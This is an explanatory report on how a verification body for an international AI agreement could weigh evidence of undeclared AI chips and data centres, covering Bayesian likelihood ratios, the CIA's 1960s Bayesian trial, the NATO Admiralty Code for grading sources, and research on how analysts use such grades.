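# Weighing evidence of undeclared AI compute for international verification

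## What undeclared AI compute is, and how evidence changes a judgment about it

Training an advanced AI model and then running it for users takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The chips are costly physical objects that few companies can make, which is why much of the research on international AI agreements starts with them. States could limit how many chips they hold, or at least declare their holdings to one another, as they have done with missiles and nuclear material. Someone would then have to judge whether the declarations were complete. The evidence would vary widely in quality and include official filings, company statements, newspaper stories, anonymous tips and satellite images.

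No organisation weighs evidence of undeclared AI compute for international verification. Intelligence services and weapons inspectors have long weighed similar evidence in other fields, sometimes badly, and most of what anyone knows about how to do it comes from them.

### What counts as undeclared

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the sites and power those chips need. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Undeclared compute is AI compute that a party has not declared, although an agreement requires it to. The verification body is whatever organisation judges whether the parties keep to the agreement.

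The definition is incomplete until an agreement says how small a holding matters, and existing proposals differ widely on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two ordinary servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. A violation on that scale would need a large building and a lot of electricity, whereas a violation of the draft treaty could fit in a cupboard. The same satellite picture could therefore be strong evidence about whether a country has undeclared compute under one text and worthless under the other.

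Writers on the subject also conflate three situations that need different evidence. A hidden site is a data centre that a party left out of its declaration. Chips missing from the records are chips that were made and sold but that no declaration accounts for. They may be in a hidden site, but they may also be in a warehouse, in small lots at twenty universities, in a declared hall whose operator under-reported its contents, or in a scrapyard. Undeclared use of a known site means that the building and its chips are declared, but the operator runs a computation there that the agreement forbids or that nobody reported.

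The literature makes these distinctions, though not always in the same words. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs in known data centres. Baker and colleagues write instead about use. They say a verifier must confirm that nobody makes undeclared use of large-scale compute, which means accounting for the use of known data centres and, separately, confirming that no one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Under that wording, an "undeclared use" can occur in a fully declared data centre, which tends to cause confusion.

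Checking for undeclared use of a known site means finding out what a computation did, using logs, meters and devices attached to the chips. That is a large subject of its own and is not discussed further here. The other two cases, hidden sites and missing chips, are easy to confuse. A shortfall of 5,000 chips in the records does not show that a hidden site exists. A hidden site can also exist without a shortfall, because its owner may have filled it with chips from a domestic factory that does not report its output, or with older chips that the records never covered.

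Chips that a company rents abroad are the hardest to assign to a state. Tan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. The Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 Blackwell chips. Nobody hid these sites. If an agreement assigns compute to the state where the chips are located, the Indonesian chips belong in Indonesia's declaration and China has left nothing out. If it assigns compute to the customer's state, China should have declared those chips even though they have never been on its territory. If the agreement doesn't specify, two parties may count the same chips, or each may leave them for the other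 to declare.

American export law has recently begun to take more account of who rents compute. When Tan wrote in May 2026, such rentals were legal. A new rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or the other countries on an arms-embargo list. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as aligning controls on remote access with controls on shipping the chips. The rule is one country's export control and doesn't require anyone to declare compute, but it shows that a government can assign rented compute by the customer's headquarters.

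A treaty could do better by asking the host to declare its chips and the customer's state to declare its rentals, so that a verification body could compare the two. Even then, the body would need evidence of who uses a data centre that is in plain view, which satellites cannot provide. Tan pointed out that a customer can spread its work over several data centres, rent through a shell company, and mask its internet address. The most likely sources of evidence are contracts, payments and people who work for the provider. From here on, rented chips count as undeclared compute only where the agreement requires some party to declare them and that party has not done so.

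### Proposals, talks and the evidence a body would have

Researchers have written detailed plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement. In an early list, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods by how much cooperation each requires. Five need no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing from satellites or aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require access. The other two require changes to chips so that they report their location or use.

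They also named a way to evade each of the five methods that need no cooperation. A state can put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, build it inside a power plant, buy through shell corporations, or keep the number of people who know very small. They propose combining methods so that one covers the gaps of another. This works only if the methods don't share the same gaps, and some plainly do. A data centre inside a power plant doesn't show up in the electricity statistics, and its heat can be attributed to the plant.

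Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, gave more engineering detail. They described six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify compliance without the others. The technical layers are not complete, and they say a determined state could probably circumvent the chip features and the attached devices until much more research is done. They say the layers that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. That ranking is fair for an agreement in full working order, but a verification body in its first years would have to rely heavily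 on the supplements until the other layers were ready.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguished unilateral verification, which a state can carry out by satellite or espionage without the other side's consent, from cooperative verification, in which the other side actively tries to prove its compliance. They judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. In their view, unilateral methods reveal the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in compute and power, but little about the computations themselves. They also made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across several distant data centres with hardly any loss of efficiency. If they are right, small sites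 matter as well as large ones.

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the closest thing to a finished treaty text. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips, tracks new ones from the factory and gathers them into monitored sites. To find the existing chips, intelligence and police agencies would pool evidence from supply-chain records, mandatory reports, open sources, power data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues state that the political will for this does not exist.

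In their diplomacy on AI in late 2026, neither the US nor China announced a limit on compute, a duty to declare it, or a body to check declarations. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on a dialogue about AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi asked that the technology stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.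 China's official account included only one line on the subject (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

A verification body, if states ever set one up, would have four kinds of source, and each goes wrong in its own way:

- Declarations by states and disclosures by companies come from the people with the strongest interest in what the figure is.
- Databases of chips and data centres rest largely on what companies and newspapers have published, so they are thinnest where secrecy is greatest.
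- Press reports and tips often go back to one person, whose access and motives the reader cannot see.
- The body's own inferences from imagery, power use and chip counts pass through several assumptions on the way from, say, megawatts to chips, and an error in any of them carries into the result.

### How a piece of evidence changes the odds

A body that weighs evidence of undeclared compute can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by concluding that undeclared compute exists when it does not, or it can miss undeclared compute that does exist. Believing tips more readily leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both.

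How much a tip should change the body's judgment depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the probability of a violation before anyone considers the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that tips of a certain kind reach the body about half of the time when a state hides a data centre, and a tenth of the time when it does not, because of grudges, rumours and honest mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. Evidence is diagnostic if this ratio is far from 1 in either direction. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the body's judgment, even if it looks dramatic.

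Bayes' rule joins the two numbers. In its simplest form it uses odds in place of probabilities:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the base rate is 2% (all figures in this example are invented). The old odds are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A tip with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 5 to 49. The new probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 5/54, or about 9%. The tip has more than quadrupled the probability, but the state is still very probably innocent.

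Counting cases shows why the probability is this low. Suppose the body asks on 1,000 occasions whether a state is hiding a data centre. At a base rate of 2%, there are 20 hidden data centres, and the body receives a tip for 10 of them. It also receives tips on 98 of the 980 occasions when the state has hidden nothing. Only 10 of the 108 tips are therefore right. If the body treated every tip as proof, it would raise 98 false alarms and still miss the 10 hidden data centres that nobody reported.

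Suppose the same tip concerns a state where the base rate is 30%. The likelihood ratio is still 5, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, which is a probability of 15/22, or about 68%. Two analysts who agree on the strength of a tip can therefore still disagree about the state because they started from different base rates. When analysts disagree, they can save time by first checking whether they differ on the base rate or the likelihood ratio.

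The likelihood ratio for a tip about a hidden data centre cannot exceed 1 divided by the rate at which innocent states attract such tips, even if every state with a hidden data centre attracts one. If one innocent state in ten attracts such a tip, the ratio is at most 10. It is usually more useful to learn how often a source accuses innocent states than to make its accusations more detailed.

### When nobody knows the base rate

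Nobody knows how often states would cheat on an AI agreement, because there has never been one. Any estimate would have to come from treaties about other weapons, and the parties would dispute the comparison. The estimate would also cause offense, because a body that put the chance of cheating at 30% for one member and 2% for another would be accusing the first before looking at any evidence.

All of this is true, but the judgment still depends on a base rate. An analyst who declines to name one, and reads a likelihood ratio of 5 as "five to one that they are cheating", has in effect assumed a base rate of 50% and arrives at a probability of 83%. That base rate is higher than most people would defend aloud. It is better to do the calculation with a range of base rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

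| Base rate | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 100 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 9% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 36% | 92% | 99% |
| 30% | 68% | 98% | nearly 100% |

After one tip, the estimates range from 5% to 68%, so people who started with different base rates may still disagree. After evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, every estimate is above 90%, and the choice of base rate matters little. The same calculation can show how strong the evidence must be to make a violation more likely than not. The body needs a likelihood ratio above 49 if it starts from 2%, but only above about 2.3 if it starts from 30%. A member state that rejects the body's starting figure can substitute its own and check the result.

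A likelihood ratio of 1,000 nearly always comes from multiplying several smaller ones, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the claim is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Suppose two tips each have a ratio of 5. If they come from two people who saw different things, the combined ratio is 25, which raises a probability of 2% to about 34%. If both people heard the story from the same colleague, the combined ratio is little more than 5.

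The base rate must also be for the same claim as the evidence. The probability that a state hides at least one large data centre may be 10%, while the probability that a particular warehouse is a hidden data centre is far below 1%, because a country has a great many warehouses. Using the state's figure for individual warehouses will produce many false alarms.

### The CIA's trial of the method

The Central Intelligence Agency tried this arithmetic with its own analysts in the 1960s. Zlotnick, who took part, described the work in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 conference paper. The problem was strategic warning, which meant judging whether the odds were moving towards an attack. He wrote the rule as R = PL, where P is the prior odds, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the revised odds. Somebody had to supply the first value of P, and Zlotnick saw "no escaping some starting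 estimate". After that, the analysts judged only L for each new item of evidence and gave no opinion on whether war was coming. If foreign troops moved to a border, they estimated how much more likely the move was if war was imminent than if it was not, perhaps twice as likely. A computer multiplied P by L and stored R as the P for the next item.

This division of labour has two advantages. An analyst who never states a conclusion has none to defend, so he has less reason to interpret the next report to fit what he said last month. It also gives people the task they seem to do better. Zlotnick cited psychologists who had found that people generally judge a single item of evidence more soundly than they combine a whole body of it. Critics in the agency objected that analysts think in words and would never agree on exact figures. Zlotnick answered that analysts who use words disagree just as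 much, but their disagreement is hidden.

Likelihood ratios are even more appealing for a verification body, because specialists in imagery, customs or electricity could give them for the evidence they understand without having to accuse a government. Someone else could set the starting odds, or the odds could be left as a range.

Zlotnick's paper does not prove that the method gives better answers. He called the results good enough to justify more testing but gave no score. A fair test was hard to arrange because in any given week most likely nothing happens, so researchers must wait many weeks to collect a few surprises. Testing the method on past crises avoids the wait but introduces hindsight bias. Tests involving hidden data centres would face the same difficulty, and any that stayed hidden would be missing from the statistics.

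The paper's more useful point is that the trouble came from evidence becoming less relevant with age. A government's assurance in January is evidence of its policy in January, but the stored odds still count it at full weight in June unless someone reduces it. An inspection that found an empty hall would also become weaker evidence over time, because the owner could fill the hall later.

Some evidence influences the thing being judged instead of only reflecting it. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically would say that such warnings are more likely if missiles are on the way, and so would raise the odds of missiles, even though Kennedy gave the warnings to lower those odds. A public threat of sanctions for hidden data centres would create the same problem. Zlotnick dealt with it by asking the analyst to imagine even odds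 before the warning and say what the odds would be after it. That answer serves as the likelihood ratio.

There is usually more than one innocent explanation, and the likelihood ratio depends on which one the evidence is compared with. Zlotnick considered a large power that threatens a small neighbour and moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out the hypothesis that it means no harm, which leaves heavy pressure short of invasion as the peaceful hypothesis. Troop movements are almost as likely under that hypothesis as under a planned invasion, so the ratio falls to about 1. Similarly, a new windowless hall with its own substation and rows of cooling units would be strong evidence of a violation if the only alternative were that nothing is going on there. It would be much weaker evidence if the state were known to be building ordinary data centres that the agreement exempts.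 If such a hall has an 80% chance of appearing where there is a violation and a 60% chance where there is only the exempt building programme, the ratio is 1.3, and the probability of a violation rises from a base rate of 2% to less than 3%.

Zlotnick thought false evidence was perhaps the hardest problem of all. An analyst has to judge both what a report would mean if it were accurate and whether it is accurate, and his opinion of the hypothesis tends to influence the second judgment. In 1962, refugees from Cuba reported objects that looked like missiles. Analysts who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe, so the reports did not change their minds as they should have. The calculation does not correct for this bias, because the bias affects the value of L before any multiplication. A verification body could at least have its staff record how far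 they trust a source, and why, before they learn what the source has reported.

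## Grading the source and grading the report: the Admiralty Code

Intelligence officers use the Admiralty Code to mark each report with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to F, rates source reliability, which is how far the officer can trust the source on a given subject, considering its record, access and motives. The number, from 1 to 6, rates information credibility, which is how believable the report is, regardless of who made it. A plausible report from a usually truthful informant might get B2.

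The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code around the time of the Second World War. According to Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited its director, John Godfrey, with devising it. NATO later adopted the code, and its members' analysts still use it. A verification body for AI compute would probably use it too, if only because many of its recruits would have learned it in earlier jobs.

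### What the grades mean

Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, quote the definitions from STANAG 2022, a NATO standard on intelligence reports. Slightly shortened, the letters are these:

| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted; officers can depend on it |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
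| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past; deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used in the past and wrong more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past and unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

And these are the numbers:

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
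| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports are good and numerous enough to make it likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a 2, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

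F and 6 come last in their columns, but they mean "cannot be judged" rather than "worst". A source gets an E when someone has checked its earlier reports and found them bad, and an F when nobody has had anything to check. An officer who reads F as one step below E will trust a first-time whistleblower less than a known fabricator. In the terms of the previous section, a report from an E source has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the odds. The ratio for an F source is unknown and could be large, and the best available guess is based on how well other newcomers in a similar position have done.

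This matters a great deal for a new organisation, because nearly all of its sources would start at F. Ulicny and colleagues point out that NATO's scheme assumes fairly few, familiar sources, with newcomers supplying only a little of the information. If every report is F6, the organisation cannot draw conclusions from any of them. They also think it unreasonable to hold all new sources equally suspect, since people are usually comfortable estimating a source's reliability indirectly. A customs clerk who has handled the shipping papers and an anonymous social media account would both get an F if the organisation had never dealt with either. It would need at least a written note of each source's access and motives beside the letter.

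Under NATO doctrine, quoted in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024), a source's reliability and a report's credibility "must be considered independently of each other". Officers are told to grade them separately because honest people make mistakes and liars sometimes tell the truth, so all 36 combinations are allowed. An A5 is a report from a trusted source that contradicts what everyone else has found, and an E1 is a known fabricator's report of something that other sources confirm.

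The definitions vary more than the tables suggest. In the version Icard prints, a 4 means that a claim is possible and there is no other information on the subject. In the wording above, it means that the claim tends to conflict with what the target is known to do. An officer might have to grade the first report ever received of a hidden data centre in a country with no history of cheating. The officer could give it a 4 because nothing else is known, a 3 because it does not conflict with the country's past behaviour, a 4 because it does (the country has always kept its agreements), or a 6 because there is nothing to compare it with. Each of these grades follows some official text. A body with staff from several services would have to choose one wording and retrain everyone in it.

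### Reliable about what?

NATO's letter grades rate a source's record but don't indicate which subjects it covers. This is a serious gap for AI compute, because the same source may know one subject very well and another hardly at all. Three invented reports show how the grades should work.

A cloud company has published figures for its own data centres for years, and inspectors have found them accurate. It now tells the verification body that a rival is hiding chips totalling 20,000 H100e. The company deserves an A or a B when it reports on its own data centres. It knows about the rival's only from shared suppliers and newly hired engineers, and it would profit from an investigation. If it has never made such a claim before, the correct letter is F, with a note about the motive. If it has accused rivals three times and inspectors found nothing each time, the letter should be D or E, and its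 accurate figures about itself shouldn't raise that grade.

The second report comes from a broker whom nobody at the body has heard of, so he gets an F for reliability. He sends a photograph of a chip's serial number and says that the chip is in an undeclared warehouse. The manufacturer can use the number to tell the body the chip's model and who bought it, however unreliable the broker is. Suppose the buyer was a declared data centre that still lists the chip as present. The report then merits attention, but the photograph cannot show where the chip is today, because the broker may have taken it in a repair shop or copied it from a sales listing. STANAG 2022 requires a grade for each separate item of information where possible, not only for the report as a whole. The body can therefore give a 1 to the claim that this chip exists and went to that buyer, while the claim that it is now in the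 warehouse gets a 6 until somebody finds a way to test it.

The last source is a satellite analyst who has measured roofs and counted cooling units at dozens of sites, nearly always correctly. She reports that a new hall has cooling for about 30 megawatts, and adds that it probably contains Nvidia's Blackwell chips. She rates an A on cooling equipment, but satellites can't see inside the hall, so her statement about the chips is a guess. It may be a good guess, based on when the hall was built and which chips were for sale that year, but a colleague who has never looked at a satellite picture could weigh those reasons just as well. The guess also affects the estimate of total computing power, because newer chips deliver more of it from the same electricity. If the whole report is filed as A2, a later reader will take the chip type as an expert's observation. Icard also quotes the same NATO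 doctrine's instruction that officers must always mark the difference between fact and interpretation, which would prevent this mistake. He adds that the scale gives them no way to do so, because both get the same letter and number.

So the body should keep a separate letter for each pairing of source and subject. The cloud company might be rated B on its own sites and F on everyone else's. Narrower subjects leave fewer checked reports behind each letter. A letter for "data centres in general" might summarise forty reports but fit none of them well, while an exact letter for "rivals' hidden sites" might summarise only two. With so few cases, a written account of how the source could know is more useful than the letter.

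### How people use the grades

Researchers have been testing the code on officers and analysts since the 1960s. Their experiments all used codes much like the one above, though none concerned AI or weapons inspection.

Icard reports figures from Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), who collected ratings that American army intelligence personnel gave during field exercises. Of 695 usable ratings, 608 (87%) were on the diagonal of the scale, where the letter and number hold the same position, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 518, about three-quarters of all ratings. In 75 of the other 87 ratings, the letter ranked higher than the number, and in 12 it ranked lower. The raters never used 21 of the 36 possible codes.

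The diagonal alone does not prove that officers ignore the rule of independence, although critics usually treat it as proof. Reliable sources should produce credible reports most of the time, so careful raters would give many B2s in an exercise where most of the material was decent. The officers' grades look worse when compared with the instructor's own solution. Their letters, which grade the source, differed from his about 15% of the time, while their numbers, which grade the report, differed about 49% of the time.

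Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) that suggests a reason. Raters seem to use the source's reliability as a cue for the report's credibility, and not the other way round. If they do, the two grades in a B2 often reflect a single judgment, and a reader who counts them as two points in the report's favour will be too confident. A verification body could guard against this by having the officer who handles the source give the letter, and a specialist in chips or power supply give the number from a copy without the source's name. The specialist would sometimes lack relevant context, such as whether the source had ever been inside the building.

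The experiments above tested people who assign grades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested people who read them, giving American army captains two tasks. In one, they saw graded reports about two camps, say A3 for one and C1 for the other, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the other, they gave a probability for each of the 25 codes from A1 to E5. A captain who chose the A3 camp should also have given A3 a higher probability than C1. In about a third of cases the answers did not match, and the great majority of captains were inconsistent at least once.

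That third includes ties, in which a captain gave both codes the same probability and then had to choose a camp anyway. The real rate of contradiction was lower, because a tie is not a contradiction. Still, many of these trained officers could not interpret their own service's code consistently within one experiment.

Samet also found that the captains' estimates depended more on the number than on the letter. Icard uses this and similar results to argue that officers treat credibility as the main grade and reliability as a correction to it. In the formal logic he built on that basis, the number sets a starting degree of belief and the letter shifts it up or down. More recent experiments give his claim less support.

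Several of these come from a group around David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency who chaired SAS-114, a NATO research group on uncertainty in intelligence. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked small samples of intelligence analysts, 57 in all, how likely information with a given code was to be accurate. The analysts gave the letter and the number about equal weight. They answered some questions twice, and their two answers seemed to differ more when the grades conflicted, as in A5, than when they agreed, as in A1.

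Kelly and colleagues, who included Mandel, Budescu and Dhami, then ran a larger version with 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Everyone rated the four extreme codes, A1, A5, E1 and E5, and two milder mixtures such as A3 and C1. For each code, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice, except the one on trustworthiness. They saw only the codes, not actual reports.

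Both groups gave higher ratings when either grade was better, and a good number helped more when the letter was also good. When the two grades conflicted, analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but they showed no preference in the milder conflicts (A3 against C1, and C5 against E3). The public showed no preference in any pair. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts preferred the code with the better letter in all three pairs, and the public did so in two. Because the wording of the question changed which grade counted for more, the body's forms should ask how likely a report is to be accurate and avoid the word "trustworthy". Accuracy was also the only rating that predicted, for all four extreme codes and in both groups, whether people said they would use the information.

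The participants rated E1 and A5 almost equally, which is worrying if the definitions are taken literally. If a 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the claim, it scarcely matters that an unreliable source also made it, and E1 should rate far above A5. The participants seem to have averaged a good grade and a bad one without considering what each grade measures.

The new experiments overturned the 2023 finding that conflicting grades make people erratic, but they did not establish the opposite. The measure in the 2023 study tended to show smaller errors when both answers were near the ends of the scale. People give such extreme answers for codes whose grades agree, such as A1 and E5, so those codes were bound to look stable. Kelly and colleagues used a measure that is slightly stricter on extreme answers. With it, the analysts were least stable on the codes whose grades agreed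 and most stable on the mild mixtures. The public were also steadier on the mild mixtures than on the sharp conflicts, with no other clear difference. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data with the new measure, the mild mixtures came out best there too. Two further comparisons, of C3 with A5 and of C3 with E1, avoided the problem by using codes that get similar average answers. One favoured the original idea and the other was inconclusive, so the question remains open.

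None of these experiments had a true answer to compare with the participants' ratings, which limits them more than their sample sizes do. They can show that two readers interpret B3 differently, or that one reader changes his mind within the hour, but not whether analysts who use the code end up believing more true reports than analysts who don't.

### The case against the code, and for it

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that methods like the Admiralty Code hide the subjectivity of a judgment when they should guide it. A grade looks like a measurement, and a reader far from the source cannot see how much opinion went into it.

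Part of their complaint is that the words are vague. In a study Icard cites, officers who put figures on such words gave answers from 10% to 99% for "probable" and from zero to 70% for "improbable". The letters are no better defined. NATO's D is for a source that has been right less than half of the time. In JC3IEDM, a related military data standard that Ulicny and colleagues found, "not usually reliable" means less than 70% accurate. A source that is right 60% of the time is therefore a D under JC3IEDM but better than a D under NATO's definition.

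They also object that the code defines credibility by corroboration. A report gets a good grade (a 1 or a 2) if it fits what the service already believes and a bad one (a 4 or a 5) if it does not. For hidden data centres, this gives bad grades to the reports the verification body most needs. The first true report of a well-hidden site will have nothing to support it, and it will also conflict with the country's record if that record is good. Any analyst who thought that Moscow would not take the risk would have given a 4 or a 5 to the Cuban refugees' reports of missiles in 1962. Ten articles that repeat one rumour can also look like confirmation, which is a problem with press reports and tips.

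Finally, the code has no rules for comparing or combining grades, so a reader can't use it to decide whether B3 is better than C2 or what to make of two reports that disagree. Ulicny and colleagues tried to work out some rules. If two usually reliable sources make the same claim, and one report is rated probably true and the other doubtful, they suggest that the combined rating should "perhaps" be possibly true. They describe the full set of rules as an open issue.

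Irwin and Mandel propose replacing the code with flexible guidelines and a numerical probability that the information is accurate. They drew up questions for analysts to consider about a source and its report. They also want collectors and analysts to work together and to revise their estimates when new information arrives. Grades can hide disagreement, just as Zlotnick said words do. Two officers may both grade a report B3 when one thinks it is 40% likely to be accurate and the other thinks 75%, and neither will find out that they disagree. If they write the percentages instead, they will notice the difference at once, and a few years later somebody can check whose estimates were better.

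The old code still has advantages. A letter takes seconds to write, needs no translation, and reveals less about a secret source than a paragraph on the source's job and motives. An officer can also assign the letter before reading the report, as the previous section recommended. And no experiment described here compared analysts using the code with analysts using percentages. Kelly and colleagues list comparing the code with newer alternatives as future work. A sensible compromise would be to keep the letter, assign it by subject, and replace the number with a percentage. Officers in 1968 got the number wrong more often than the letter, and the number is the part that Irwin and Mandel's objection to corroboration applies to.

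### What it takes to turn a grade into a likelihood ratio

Neither a grade nor a probability of accuracy is a likelihood ratio, and an analyst who wants to use Bayes' rule has to get from one to the other. Suppose a source's past reports have turned out to be true 80% of the time, which most officers would call a B. It is tempting to divide 80 by 20 and use a ratio of 4. This is right only if claims of the kind the source made are true half of the time anyway. In general,

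likelihood ratio = odds that the source's past claims were true ÷ odds that claims of that kind are true anyway

The second quantity covers all similar claims that could have been made, not just those the source made. If the source earned its 80% record by predicting which announced data centres would open on schedule, and 80% of all announced data centres do, it has done no better than someone picking projects at random, so its reports have a ratio of 1. The table applies the formula to four sources, each with a record of 80%, and shows how one report of a hidden data centre would change a base rate of 2%. All the figures are invented.

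| How often such claims are true anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a hidden data centre after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 42% |
| 50% | 4 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 1% |

All four sources would usually be graded B, but the result ranges from 1% to 42%. To convert a letter grade into a number, the body therefore has to know how hard the source's earlier questions were as well as how many it got right. It must also assume that the source is as good on hidden sites as it was on the earlier subject. The examples of the cloud company and the satellite analyst should make the body wary of that assumption.

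A source's record also needs enough cases. If 16 of a source's 20 checked reports were true, the 95% interval for its long-run accuracy is about 56% to 94%. For claims that are true half of the time anyway, that range corresponds to a likelihood ratio between about 1.3 and 16. In its first years, the body is unlikely to have even 20 checked reports about hidden sites from all its sources combined. It could build up records faster by asking sources about declared sites that its inspectors have already visited, provided the sources do not know which sites have been visited.

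The number in the code is harder to convert than the letter, and there is a good case for leaving it out of the calculation. A 1 means that other sources have confirmed the claim, but their reports will enter the calculation separately. Ulicny and colleagues give the example of two sources that make the same statement, each graded A2. Because each supports the other, both statements can rise to A1. If each report deserves a ratio of 5 on its own, the two together raise a base rate of 2% to 34%, as in the previous section. If an analyst instead uses a ratio of 15 for each because both are now graded A1, the product is 225 and the probability is 82%. The increase comes entirely from counting the same agreement again. A 5 errs in the other direction, because it marks a report down for being surprising when the base rate already accounts for the surprise.

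The percentages that Irwin and Mandel propose have a milder form of this problem. An analyst who calls a report of a hidden data centre 70% likely to be accurate has presumably considered how rare hidden data centres are. His 70% implies a likelihood ratio of about 114 if he started from 2%, but only about 5 if he started from 30%. A colleague who receives only the 70% cannot tell where he started, and may apply her own base rate on top of his. The analyst should report his starting point along with the percentage, or give the likelihood ratio directly, as the CIA's analysts did in the trial that Zlotnick described.

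### Other ways of grading

Under Intelligence Community Directive 206, the sourcing rule for finished American intelligence reports, analysts describe in sentences what bears on the quality of a source, such as its access, its possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. They should also sum up the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. Unlike a letter grade, a sentence can state that a source saw the purchase orders but has never been in the building. But nobody can sort or count sentences, or check after five years how often "generally reliable reporting" was right. A verification body could add such a sentence to the letter grade with little extra work.

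Icard favours a smaller grid of nine categories, which cross an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with a true, indeterminate or false message. Experiments suggest that raters in practice sort the six levels of each Admiralty scale into about three. Icard's categories are clearer than C4 or D3. But the body is trying to find out whether the message is true, so most reports of hidden compute would have to start as indeterminate. The grid would therefore be more useful for classifying old cases than for judging new ones.

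Newspapers, court papers and government reports pose a different problem, because the reader has usually never met the author. Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, developed a scheme for such open sources while building a database of plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They scored each source separately for objectivity and competence. The Admiralty letter combines the two, although a biased expert and an honest amateur make different kinds of mistakes. Ackerman and Pinson then counted the independent sources that recorded each incident, treating several articles from one institution, or several sources with the same bias, as one source. They also marked individual details, such as the place, when sources disagreed about them or only one source reported them.

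Ackerman and Pinson graded 449 incidents from 1990 to 2010. When they left out all but the best-supported incidents, the share in which the authorities caught a perpetrator changed by 13 percentage points. Including the weaker incidents more than doubled the number of cases in Russia and Eastern Europe in which somebody was said to possess a weapon. Grading therefore affects the results, but the stricter results may not be closer to the truth, because an arrest produces court records and news stories, and an incident without an arrest may be poorly documented for that reason alone. Similarly, the best-documented sites in a database of data centres may be the ones whose owners wanted publicity.

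Their strictest rule excludes from the total any source that scores low on either objectivity or competence. In a database of terrorist incidents, this removes propaganda, and other sources are usually available. For AI compute, the best-informed source on a data centre is nearly always its owner, who is also the least impartial. A verification body that applied the rule would have to disregard most of the declarations it was set up to check.

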